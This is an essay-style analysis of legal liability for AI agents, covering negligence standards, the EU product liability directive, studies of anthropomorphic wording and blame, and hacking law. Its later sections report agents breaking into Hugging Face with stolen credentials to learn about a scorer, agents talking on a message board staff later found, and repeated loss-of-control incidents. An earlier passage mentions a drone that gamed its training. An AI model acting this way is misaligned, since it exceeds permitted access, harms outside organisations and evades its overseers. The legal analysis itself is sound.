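Reasonable care must be judged against a standard, and the obvious one is a reasonable person doing the same job. Chagal-Feferkorn points out that the law now treats people and algorithms differently even when they do identical work. If a patient received a wrong diagnosis, the claim would follow different rules depending on whether a doctor or a program had made it.

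Abbott objects to this difference because it discourages the use of safer machines. A human driver pays only for negligent driving, but the supplier of driving software is probably strictly liable for the accidents it causes. Abbott would change the rule in stages:

1. The supplier proves that the machine is safer on average than a reasonable person at a task that a person could do.
2. The court then considers whether the machine's act was negligent, and not whether the supplier designed the machine badly.
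3. If the act was negligent, the supplier pays, since a computer owns nothing and the threat of liability does not influence it.
4. Once computers are clearly safer than people and practical to use, courts judge human defendants by what a computer would have done. Eventually they judge computers by that standard too.

The rule would cover a taxi's driving software but not its engine, because a person can do the work of the software but not of the engine. A supplier could also lose its advantage and face strict liability again. In Abbott's hypothetical example, this happens when Tesla predicts one death per 200 million miles and claimants then prove one per 50 million. In the last stage, people would pay for almost every accident they caused, however hard they tried to avoid it.

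Abbott may overstate the problem. Selbst explains that American law applies strict liability to manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its blueprint, such as a soda bottle that explodes. For design faults, courts often weigh costs against benefits, much as Hand did. Copies of a program rarely differ from the original, so most software faults are design faults, and suppliers may already face something close to negligence. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, also thinks the law can protect accident victims without overturning conventional liability. The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident.

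Other writers want a standard made for machines. In *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, Chagal-Feferkorn (2021) proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that allows for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions. This standard would not cover all software. In *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, Chagal-Feferkorn (2019) separates ordinary products from "thinking algorithms" by how well the reasons for product liability apply to them.

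In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) argues that a human standard would be too low, because AI should outperform people at many tasks, and that there are often too few similar algorithms to compare. Diamantis would call an algorithm negligent if it causes injury more often than people and AI systems combined do in the same activity. Suppose that receptionists make 800,000 bookings a year and wrongly displace 3 patients in every 1,000, while AI agents make 200,000 and displace 1 in every 1,000. Together they displace 2,600 patients in 1,000,000 bookings, or 2.6 per 1,000. A new agent that displaces 2 per 1,000 would pass. If agents later take over 800,000 of the bookings, the combined rate falls to 1.4, and the same agent would fail even though its own rate is still 2.

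Rane describes two more tests from product law. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the alternative design test, it is defective if the makers could have used a reasonable safer design and did not. Neither test requires a court to decide what the machine is like inside.

### Safer on average, but wrong where anyone would be right

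These tests conflict when applied to a machine whose mistakes are rare but strange. Suppose one of the agents displaces 1 patient in 1,000, while receptionists displace 3. All the agent's mistakes happen because it reads only the title of each calendar entry, and staff sometimes type the patient's name in the notes box underneath, where any receptionist would see it.

| Test | What the court compares | Result |
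|---|---|---|
| Reasonable person | The act with what a careful person would have done | Negligent |
| Reasonable computer, first version (Abbott) | The same, once the supplier has proved that the agent is safer on average | Negligent, and the supplier pays |
| Reasonable computer, later version (Abbott) | The act with what other computers would have done | Not negligent if other agents have the same blind spot |
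| Reasonable algorithm (Chagal-Feferkorn) | The act with that of an algorithm, allowing for differences from people | Depends on how much to allow |
| Combined rate (Diamantis) | The agent's injury rate with that of people and AI together | Not negligent |
| Consumer expectations | The agent's safety with what its users expect | Probably defective |
| Alternative design | The design with a feasible safer one | Defective if reading the notes is cheap |

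Courts don't excuse a person's lapse because of a good record. A driver who has gone thirty years without an accident and then runs a red light is negligent. Selbst cites the tort scholar Mark Grady's observation that negligence law requires "perfect compliance" and punishes even a momentary lapse. Supporters of the combined rate can say that the agent has already prevented two out of every three of these accidents, and that clinics might keep a more dangerous system if the developer had to pay for the remaining one. But a company that could set its good average against its worst mistakes would have a lighter duty than the receptionist it replaced. The rate can also be too harsh, because an agent with a poor record would count as negligent even in an accident that nobody could have avoided.

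Rane argues that the type of mistake matters as well as the number, and asks whether a person could understand a mistake, work around it and limit the damage. A patient dealing with a hurried receptionist knows to ask for confirmation, but nobody would think to ask whether the agent reads the notes box.

A purely human standard also has a gap, because it would pass an agent that checked only as many bookings as a receptionist could, even if the agent could compare every booking at ten clinics in a second. The alternative design test deals with both kinds of failure, since the court only has to ask whether a cheap change would have prevented the harm. Its weakness is hindsight, because another round of testing always looks cheap after an accident. Selbst warns that if courts reasoned this way, developers would in effect be strictly liable. The notes box is a fairly easy case because a developer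 who watched receptionists at work for a morning would have learned about it.

### The people who supervise the machine

A clinic could have a receptionist approve every booking before it takes effect. If she misses a mistake, the stranger might sue over her negligence. Selbst thinks AI makes such claims hard to win, for four reasons.

Users often cannot tell when the system is wrong. In one study, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was real, probably because people with asthma noticed their symptoms sooner and hospitals treated them urgently. The researchers had built the model so that people could inspect it, and doctors could see that its conclusion made no medical sense. But if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, Selbst argues, doctors would not have known whether to believe it.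 When using the tool is reasonable and nobody can detect the error, the user is not careless for missing it.

People are also bad at monitoring a machine that usually works. If 1 booking in 1,000 is wrong, a receptionist who approves 200 a day would see an error about once a week. Drivers of partly automated cars have the same trouble when they suddenly have to take back control, and doctors who receive too many computer warnings start to ignore them. Courts could demand exceptional attention from users, or accept ordinary attention and leave more victims without compensation. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled.

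Selbst's other reasons concern security and fairness. Attackers can make a system fail in ways that its user cannot see. Researchers have, for example, made a program misread a stop sign by putting stickers on it. And a system that reduces accidents overall may injure some groups more than others, for example if it detects pedestrians with light skin more reliably. Negligence law deals with one person's conduct at a time and has no settled way of judging such a trade-off.

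Selbst was writing about tools that recommend an action to a person, who can reject an absurd recommendation. One drone in training learned to fly out of its circle because its trainers would then switch it off and carry it back to the centre. If a program had told a human pilot to do this, the pilot would have ignored it. When a scheduling agent works alone, no one reviews its decisions before they take effect. Its users can still be careless, but earlier, when they choose the agent, decide what it may change and respond to the first complaints. A court can judge these decisions more easily than a receptionist's glance at a screen. But Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the possibility that negligence is the wrong framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders.

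### What depends on the label

A court that treats the agent's conduct like an employee's negligence would naturally hold the clinic liable as the employer, while one that treats the agent as a defective product would hold the developer liable. Abbott would make the supplier pay in both cases, but the difference would matter to most clinics and developers. Selbst objects to moving every claim into product liability, because professionals could then escape their duty of care by buying a more advanced computer.

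Some writers would let the label vary with the case. In an abstract that Robinette reproduces, Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey argue that negligence, product liability and strict liability should each govern different uses of AI and different harms. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sorts cases into pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift, according to how the user and the agent worked together. Ordinary rules on defects and warnings would still govern pure tool use. For collaborative planning, Yao draws on Bratman's theory and on the rules for people who act in concert. A user who worked out with the agent how to clear a full calendar would then be in a different position from one who typed a single request.

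Whether a machine is called negligent or defective also affects which losses victims can recover. Courts in negligence cases are often reluctant to compensate people whose only losses are financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts widen the duty of care so that victims can recover for these losses when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Courts would use the comparison to help define the duty, without having to find that the model did wrong.

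The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly includes software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither set of rules, because the old rules cover only products marketed before that date. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrects the date.

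Claimants under the directive must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are "entitled to expect" or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The agent that ignores the notes box could well be defective under this test, whatever its average performance. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so this standard, unlike Diamantis's, does not tighten automatically.

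Several rules help claimants who cannot see inside a complicated system. Once a claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, and if it does not, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A developer cannot avoid liability by showing that a later software update under its control introduced the defect. It does have a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, unless national law removes that defence. The developer of an agent that failed in an unprecedented way would probably rely on it.

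The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Patients whose illness gets worse because an agent overwrote their appointment could claim against its developer. A stranger who lost only $200 probably could not, because the loss did not result from any of these kinds of damage, and the clinic's calendar is professional data. Hugging Face could not claim either, since only natural persons can. The directive leaves national negligence law in place for these victims, who would have to show that someone at the clinic or the developer should have taken more care.

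## How describing machines in human terms affects judgments of fault

Many critics of the AI industry believe that describing software in human terms leads people to blame the wrong party. A lawyer for the stranger who lost an appointment might tell jurors that the clinic's software deleted a booking, while the clinic's lawyer might prefer to say that an AI agent decided to cancel it. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, object to talk of AI systems learning, thinking and deciding because they think it is inaccurate and lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation. According to Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), human-like terms in policy can make developers and deployers seem less in charge of what happens.

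Human terms do not always favour companies, however. When Ohm replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", the change made OpenAI look worse.

### Wishful names and the android fallacy

The names programmers give to parts of a program do not affect what it does. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised AI researchers for choosing names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to prove, and he is likely to mislead himself before anyone else. McDermott recommended meaningless labels like G0034, so that the researcher would have to convince people that G0034 understood something. He thought the General Problem Solver, an early program, would have caused much less excitement if it had been called the Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

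A court would make the mistake McDermott described if it treated a software component labelled "intention" as evidence of intention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses a newer example. Many researchers call the text that a model writes before answering its "reasoning" or "thoughts", while others would prefer "intermediate computations". A juror who hears that an agent "thought about" breaking into a company may take this for a confession, whether or not the text helped cause the break-in. McDermott's point, however, was about the burden of proof. Tests might show that G0034 does understand something, and naming it "UNDERSTAND" would then no longer be wishful.

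Richards and Smart (2016) raised a similar worry about law in *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*. Lawyers often make sense of a new technology through a metaphor, and a bad metaphor can produce bad law. Richards and Smart most want lawyers to reject the "android fallacy", the idea that robots are "just like people" and that humanoid robots differ meaningfully from other robots. They point out that even people in laboratories call cameras "eyes" and say that robots are "scared" of obstacles. They regard robots as tools and expect them to remain tools for many years, but they accept that the link between a person's commands and a robot's behaviour becomes harder to trace as the robot becomes more autonomous.

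A warehouse robot surely should not get different legal treatment because it has a face. But people can say that a scheduling agent is trying to free a slot without thinking it is just like a person, as they do when they say that a dog wants to go out. Calling the agent a "tool" is also a metaphor, and the word fits a hammer better than an agent that finds another method when its first attempt fails.

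The philosopher Adriana Placani argued in 2024 that anthropomorphism is a kind of hype, because it exaggerates what a system can do. Placani also called it a fallacy, because it involves believing, or inferring from human-like behaviour, that a system has a human trait it lacks. Placani thinks this distorts moral judgments, including those about who is responsible and whether to trust the system. However, a description is fallacious in this way only if the machine lacks the trait. Placani's argument therefore cannot refute the functional view of intention, because the dispute is about whether the machine has the trait.

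### Three separate mistakes

Complaints about describing machines in human terms tend to treat three mistakes as one. People may credit a machine with a mind it lacks, excuse its makers, or treat a complicated system as a simple tool. Each mistake can occur without the others. People can credit a dog that bites a postman with a mind and still hold its owner responsible. A manager who blames "a computer error" excuses the company without crediting the computer with any thoughts. A clinic that thinks of its scheduling agent as an ordinary calendar may let it edit every patient's booking, because ordinary calendars don't search for ways to fit an appointment into a full day.

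Elish's "moral crumple zone" is mostly about the third mistake. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by shifting blame to its operator. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut, and many people blamed them for the accident. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height lost control. The operators and pilots made errors, but the design of the systems had made those errors more likely.

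People blamed the humans because they assumed the humans were in control. They didn't have to think that the control panel or the autopilot had a mind. Experiments have found something similar with AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found in its first study that participants held a person more responsible for a morally bad outcome if the person's teammate was an AI system than if it was another human. The researchers then examined whether perceptions of autonomy explained this difference. If people see the AI as less able to act independently, they may assume the human was in charge.

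Judges may be especially prone to this mistake. *Robots in American Law* describes how they use robots as figures of speech. They say, for example, that a judge should not apply the law "robotically", or that someone who commits a crime under another person's robotic control might escape punishment. In these comparisons, a robot exercises no judgment.

### Guilty minds in a potato field

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people would find it absurd to blame a robot. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this with a story about a farming company, Shill & Co., whose potato fields are managed by Jarvis. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The researchers varied three things:

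- Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot that "can make its own decisions".
- Jarvis either knew about the side effect or did not.
- Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

Each of the 513 American participants read one of the twelve versions. They rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, whether Jarvis knew the water would be polluted, and whether Jarvis wanted to pollute it.

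Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot, and they ascribed similar levels of knowledge and desire to all three. Whether Jarvis knew about the side effect affected blame much more than the kind of agent did. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4% for the kind of agent. Participants in every version tended to disagree that Jarvis wanted the pollution, so they distinguished between foreseeing a harm and aiming at it, much as the law does.

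Stuart and Kneer also checked whether people were speaking loosely. They offered participants weaker wordings, such as that the robot "knew" in quotation marks or merely had information. Participants did not show a stronger preference for these wordings when describing the robot than when describing the human.

The story itself stated that Jarvis knew about the side effect, which makes these results less surprising. Participants who agreed that the robot knew may simply have been accepting the facts of the story. The experiment shows that people will apply the idea of a guilty mind to a machine when somebody describes it that way, but not that they would reach this description themselves from a log of commands.

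The one difference was that participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company when people fell ill. They also blamed it less than they did when nobody was harmed. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want to find someone who can really be held to account. The evidence that harm reduced blame for the robot was statistically weak, but if the effect is real, it would make juries less likely to let a company shift blame onto its machine.

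In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart reused their potato field case to test how sophisticated a robot must be before people blame it. Each of the 347 participants considered one of three robots. The simplest had concepts such as potato and dollar but not pollution or human health. The second also had the concepts of pollution and human health, could talk, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced had all of these abilities and something like emotions. All three robots estimated a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater and used the fertiliser anyway. Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, but the emotions made no difference. Véliz holds that a being without feelings cannot be a moral agent, but these participants do not seem to have applied that condition.

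Kneer and Stuart conclude that people transfer blame from a company to its robot as robots become more sophisticated. Participants rated the company's conduct as less wrong when its robot was more advanced, but the difference in blame just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Participants may have been judging the company's choice correctly rather than transferring blame, because a company that lets a robot with no concept of human health choose its fertiliser has behaved worse than one that uses a better robot.

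### Choosing the means

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a story closer to the Hugging Face break-in. A user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does it by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and the user's at 45. In a second study, with just over fifty people in each group, the researchers varied who had chosen the goal and who had chosen the hacking.

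| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Blame depended on who chose the means, and hardly at all on whether the AI had also chosen the goal. The law is similar for an employee who breaks the rules to carry out an innocent instruction.

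The first two studies mentioned no developer, so participants might have blamed the AI in place of the people who built it. But when Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants judged the developer to be a major cause and reduced the user's share of causation, not the AI's. They also judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing. So participants did not treat the AI simply as another person, although many were willing to blame it.

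### Whether the wording matters

All these stories gave the machine knowledge or choices. The objection to describing machines in human terms raises a narrower question, whether different words for the same facts change who gets blamed. Wording can have this effect when the facts concern people. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky described a restaurant accident in two ways. In one version Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. Readers of the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more.

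*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) reports an experiment using two versions of a story about a chatbot called Dr. A.I., whose dangerous cure for a cold puts several people in hospital and kills one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice and "made an error". In the instrument version, a company designed Dr. A.I. to provide advice, and the chatbot generated a dangerous recommendation. Students rated everyone's responsibility from 1 to 100. The final sample was 122 students, after the researchers excluded those who did not finish or could not recall the story.

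The average ratings barely differed between versions. The AI's responsibility was rated 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version. The company's was rated 72.1 and 69.3, slightly higher in the agent version, although that wording was expected to reduce it. Petersen and Almor found effects only with statistical models that accounted for participants' experience with AI. In these models, students with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version, and the agent wording reduced the company's responsibility. The ratings were bunched at 0, 50 and 100, so averages can conceal real differences, but an effect that depends on the choice of model needs a larger study to confirm it. Petersen (2025), in *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, reports further evidence that agentive wording can increase an AI's perceived responsibility, for good outcomes as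 well as bad.

A much larger experiment found that describing AI in human terms had almost no effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked Americans to read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the packets used human terms. One of these included the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked a user, a developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms, and answered questions about AI's effects on work, safety and society. The analysis covered 815 people, including 97 who read alarming articles about AI instead.

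With the results for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human wording on twelve of thirteen measures, including all three rankings of responsibility, and was inconclusive on the other. The alarming articles did change people's views about AI's impact on society and about safety testing, so a single reading session can change some opinions.

However, the alarming articles also did not change how participants ranked users and developers. Those rankings may be hard to change with any general reading, which would make the lack of an effect from human wording weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter. The packets also gave background about AI, while a juror hears a description of the particular event. Hou and colleagues add that small effects could build up over years of exposure. The available experiments therefore do not establish that human wording distorts judgments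 of fault, or rule out that it could do so in a trial.

### What mock jurors do with the machine's share

A court cannot order an AI system to pay, so it matters who is blamed for the harm it causes. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied this with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. After learning the basic tests for negligence, each participant judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted business data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself.

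Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Participants did so in nearly 40% of judgments about the manuscript and the deleted data, but in 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan.

The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. The table shows two natural ways to reassign a 15% share first given to the AI, followed by what one participant actually did.

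| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| The company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the compensation by the victim's share of the fault, this participant's change of mind would lower it from $90,000 to $75,000.

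Participants had blamed the AI in 97 judgments. In 71 of them (73%), the victim or the user ended up with more fault than if the company had taken the AI's whole share. The increase fell on the victim alone in 23 cases, the user alone in 31 and both in 17. Much of it came from rescaling the remaining shares in proportion, as courts often do when one wrongdoer cannot pay. Compared with those proportional shares, the victim or the user gained extra fault in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

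The higher figure is alarming only to someone who thinks the company should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer answers for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to that view. About a quarter of the 97 judgments also came from the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, which they had written so that the company played no part in causing the harm. The study had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time without hearing that the AI could bear none, so some people may have changed their minds for other reasons.

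Nguyen and colleagues asked participants how far the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves, and how far those systems can feel pain and pleasure. The correlations with blaming the AI were only 0.12 and 0.11, and neither differed reliably from zero. This counts against the simple explanation that people blame machines because they anthropomorphize them, but the test was limited. The questions were not about the AI systems in the cases, and two-thirds of participants gave the lowest possible rating on both questions about feeling, which left little variation to measure.

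The participants' explanations suggest another reason. One gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone first. Others wrote that the AI had shown a lack of care. They seem to have compared what the system did with what a careful party would have done, which doesn't require an opinion about the system's inner life. Participants likewise tended to assign more fault to people and companies that had both a duty and the ability to prevent the harm.

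In the last stage, participants learned how percentages of fault translate into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed. Some legal rules have a sharp threshold. Under contributory negligence, a victim with even 1% of the fault gets nothing. Under joint and several liability, a company with 1% may have to pay everything except the victim's own share. Two milder rules put the threshold at 50% for victims and 51% for defendants. The researchers expected participants to adjust their findings to help the victim, but only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only rules without one. Across the four rules combined, the share of findings on the victim's side of the threshold rose by 3.9 percentage points, but no single rule had a clear effect. Most participants who crossed a threshold and explained their findings gave new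 factual arguments and did not mention money. One cut the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49% and repeated almost the same explanation as before.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. A victim could then collect from the company even if jurors had shifted the AI's share of the fault to a user with no money. The rule would not help victims if jurors had shifted that share to the victims themselves.

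### "The AI did it" as a defence

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, read in a reply from the airline's chatbot that customers could claim the bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Another page of the website contradicted this. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. He awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

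Rivers used the phrase "separate legal entity" to summarize what the airline was in effect arguing. He treated the chatbot as part of the website, so he did not have to discuss whether chatbots have minds. That approach worked well for a program that answered questions on a web page, but it would be less helpful for agents like OpenAI's, which did their damage on another company's computers.

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or point to the fault of other people. Courts can apply the law without deciding whether the system had intentions.

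AB 316 restricts what defendants can argue, but jurors may blame the machine unprompted, as Nguyen and colleagues' participants did. A company can still argue that the user or the victim was careless. Colorado has gone further for certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions, where Nguyen and colleagues report that a 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

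### When human terms are the most accurate

Some critics would replace human terms altogether. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) denies that AI systems make "mistakes" or answer questions. Glessmer (2026) summarises replacements that Inie, Bender and Peter Zukerman recommend. For example, "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". This is a clear improvement if the students chose what to do and ChatGPT helped them do it.

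The same method can produce false statements about an agent that chooses how to carry out its task. Suppose the clinic's agent tries to cancel the stranger's booking, gets an error message, and succeeds with a different command. A witness could describe this in several ways.

| Description | What it gets right | What is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic used software to cancel the booking. | The clinic put the agent to work. | Nobody at the clinic chose to cancel anything. |
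| An entry disappeared from the calendar. | The result | Any cause |
| The agent cancelled the booking to free the slot, and tried another command when the first one failed. | The result, the aim and the second attempt | Who gave the agent access to the calendar |
| The agent stole the slot because it didn't care about the patient. | The patient lost the slot. | There is no evidence of dishonesty or indifference. |

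The first description avoids anthropomorphism, but it suggests that the clinic intended the cancellation when it was at most careless. The third uses the language of aims and is the most informative. An engineer could list every calculation the agent's model performed, but jurors could not tell from the list that the agent would try again after an error. This is the practical case for what Dennett calls the intentional stance. Freire and colleagues are generally wary of human terms, but accept that they can be useful shorthand if speakers make clear how much they mean by them.

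Different verbs need different evidence. A log can show that an agent tried again, and reruns can show that it would have left the booking alone if the slot had already been free, but neither can show that it felt contempt for the patient. Summerfield and colleagues criticize researchers who write as if models had human motives, and their criticism applies when nobody has tested whether the verb fits. A judge could let witnesses say that the agent "tried" when the log supports it, but not that it "didn't care", and could require them to say who gave the agent its access.

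## What happens when a law requires intent and no human had it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get in, but nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The main American hacking law punishes people who intentionally break into computers. This is awkward for prosecutors, because the agents are not legally people and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in.

### What the hacking law requires

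Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986. It contains several offences, each with its own mental element.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|
| Obtaining information | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtained information. |
| Fraud | The defendant knowingly did so with intent to defraud, and obtained something of value. |
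| Deliberate damage | The defendant knowingly sent a program or command, and so intentionally caused damage. |
| Reckless damage | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and recklessly caused damage. |
| Other damage | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and caused damage and loss. |

Nobody can commit any of these offences through carelessness alone. The 1986 Act also changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in an earlier version of the information offence. The Senate committee explained that the access must have been the person's "conscious objective", which is nearly the Model Penal Code's definition of purpose.

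*AI Gone Rogue* (2026), by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish of the American law firm Ballard Spahr, nevertheless describes a possible case against AI companies for the offence of reckless damage. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI consciously disregarded a known risk if it disabled a model's safeguards, told the model to exploit software flaws and left it a limited connection to the internet.

But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A burglar who breaks into a house and recklessly knocks over a lamp would satisfy such a rule, but a man whose dog gets into the house and knocks over the lamp would not, even if he had fenced his garden badly.

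Neither precedent that Cohen and colleagues cite removes this difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a program that copied itself between computers and crashed many of them. The court upheld his conviction although he had not wanted the crashes. But he had designed the program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried, inadequately, to contain its agents. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the company meant to send the software update, which was faulty, and the court decided only that the car owner's claim could go ahead.

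Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only over a violation of it, so they have to prove the same intentional access. The Act also rules out civil claims under it for the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face could not use it to sue OpenAI for building a careless test. It could still try an ordinary negligence claim.

British prosecutors would face a similar problem. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access. The law firm sees a possible gap in the law when someone negligently or recklessly releases a system that can do harm.

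### The agents, the employees and the company

On the functional view, the agents are the most likely to have had the required state of mind. They broke in to learn about the scorer, and they wrote that the attack was outside their task. A human hacker who left such notes would struggle to argue that the access was accidental. The notes do not show that the agents knew every fact that made the access unauthorised, but repeated use of stolen credentials would be strong evidence of that knowledge.

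None of this makes AI agents defendants. The CFAA's definition of a person lists individuals, companies and several other bodies, and ends with any "legal or other entity". A prosecutor could argue that an agent is such an entity, but courts would probably read the phrase as covering organisations, and nobody could fine or imprison the agent even if it were convicted.

An employee who had ordered the attack would be guilty even though agents carried it out. Under federal law, someone who "willfully causes" another to commit a criminal act can be punished as if he had done it himself, so the agent's own state of mind would not matter. No evidence of such an order has emerged. An employee would not be an accomplice either, because an accomplice must want the crime to succeed, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains.

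Staff had some warning. In the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib says that someone at OpenAI discovered in May that agents were using a message board, and deleted it without raising an alarm. He mentions speculation that this person saw only one agent posting. He also suspects that staff were so used to agents exceeding their limits that one more case did not alarm them.

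If Salib is right about that, the staff knew of a general danger, which can make a person reckless. That knowledge could also support a finding of wilful blindness if someone suspected that agents were breaking into other companies' computers and deliberately avoided finding out, but deleting the board and carrying on looks more like complacency.

A company's state of mind normally comes from its employees. Federal courts convict a company when an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, but here no employee is guilty. Prosecutors could try to combine what different employees knew, as the court did in the *Bank of New England* case. One employee may have known about the message board, another about the connection to the outside, and a third about how well the agents could hack. Together, these facts might amount to awareness of a serious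 risk, but not to an aim of getting into Hugging Face.

Even the recklessness is open to dispute. Cohen and colleagues, writing in early August, relied on OpenAI's statement that it had reduced the models' cybersecurity guardrails. In September, Salib reported that the models still had much of the standard training meant to prevent misconduct. A jury might conclude that OpenAI removed the safeguards from a dangerous system, or that it wrongly trusted the safeguards it had left in place.

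### Whether the next break-in would be knowing

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks such a charge is more plausible. Kajunju believes that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it did not know they might, and that after a second, third or fourth incident, the next one would be at least knowing.

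Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegations that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Not all of these incidents necessarily involved hacking another organisation, but they make it harder for OpenAI to claim that it was surprised.

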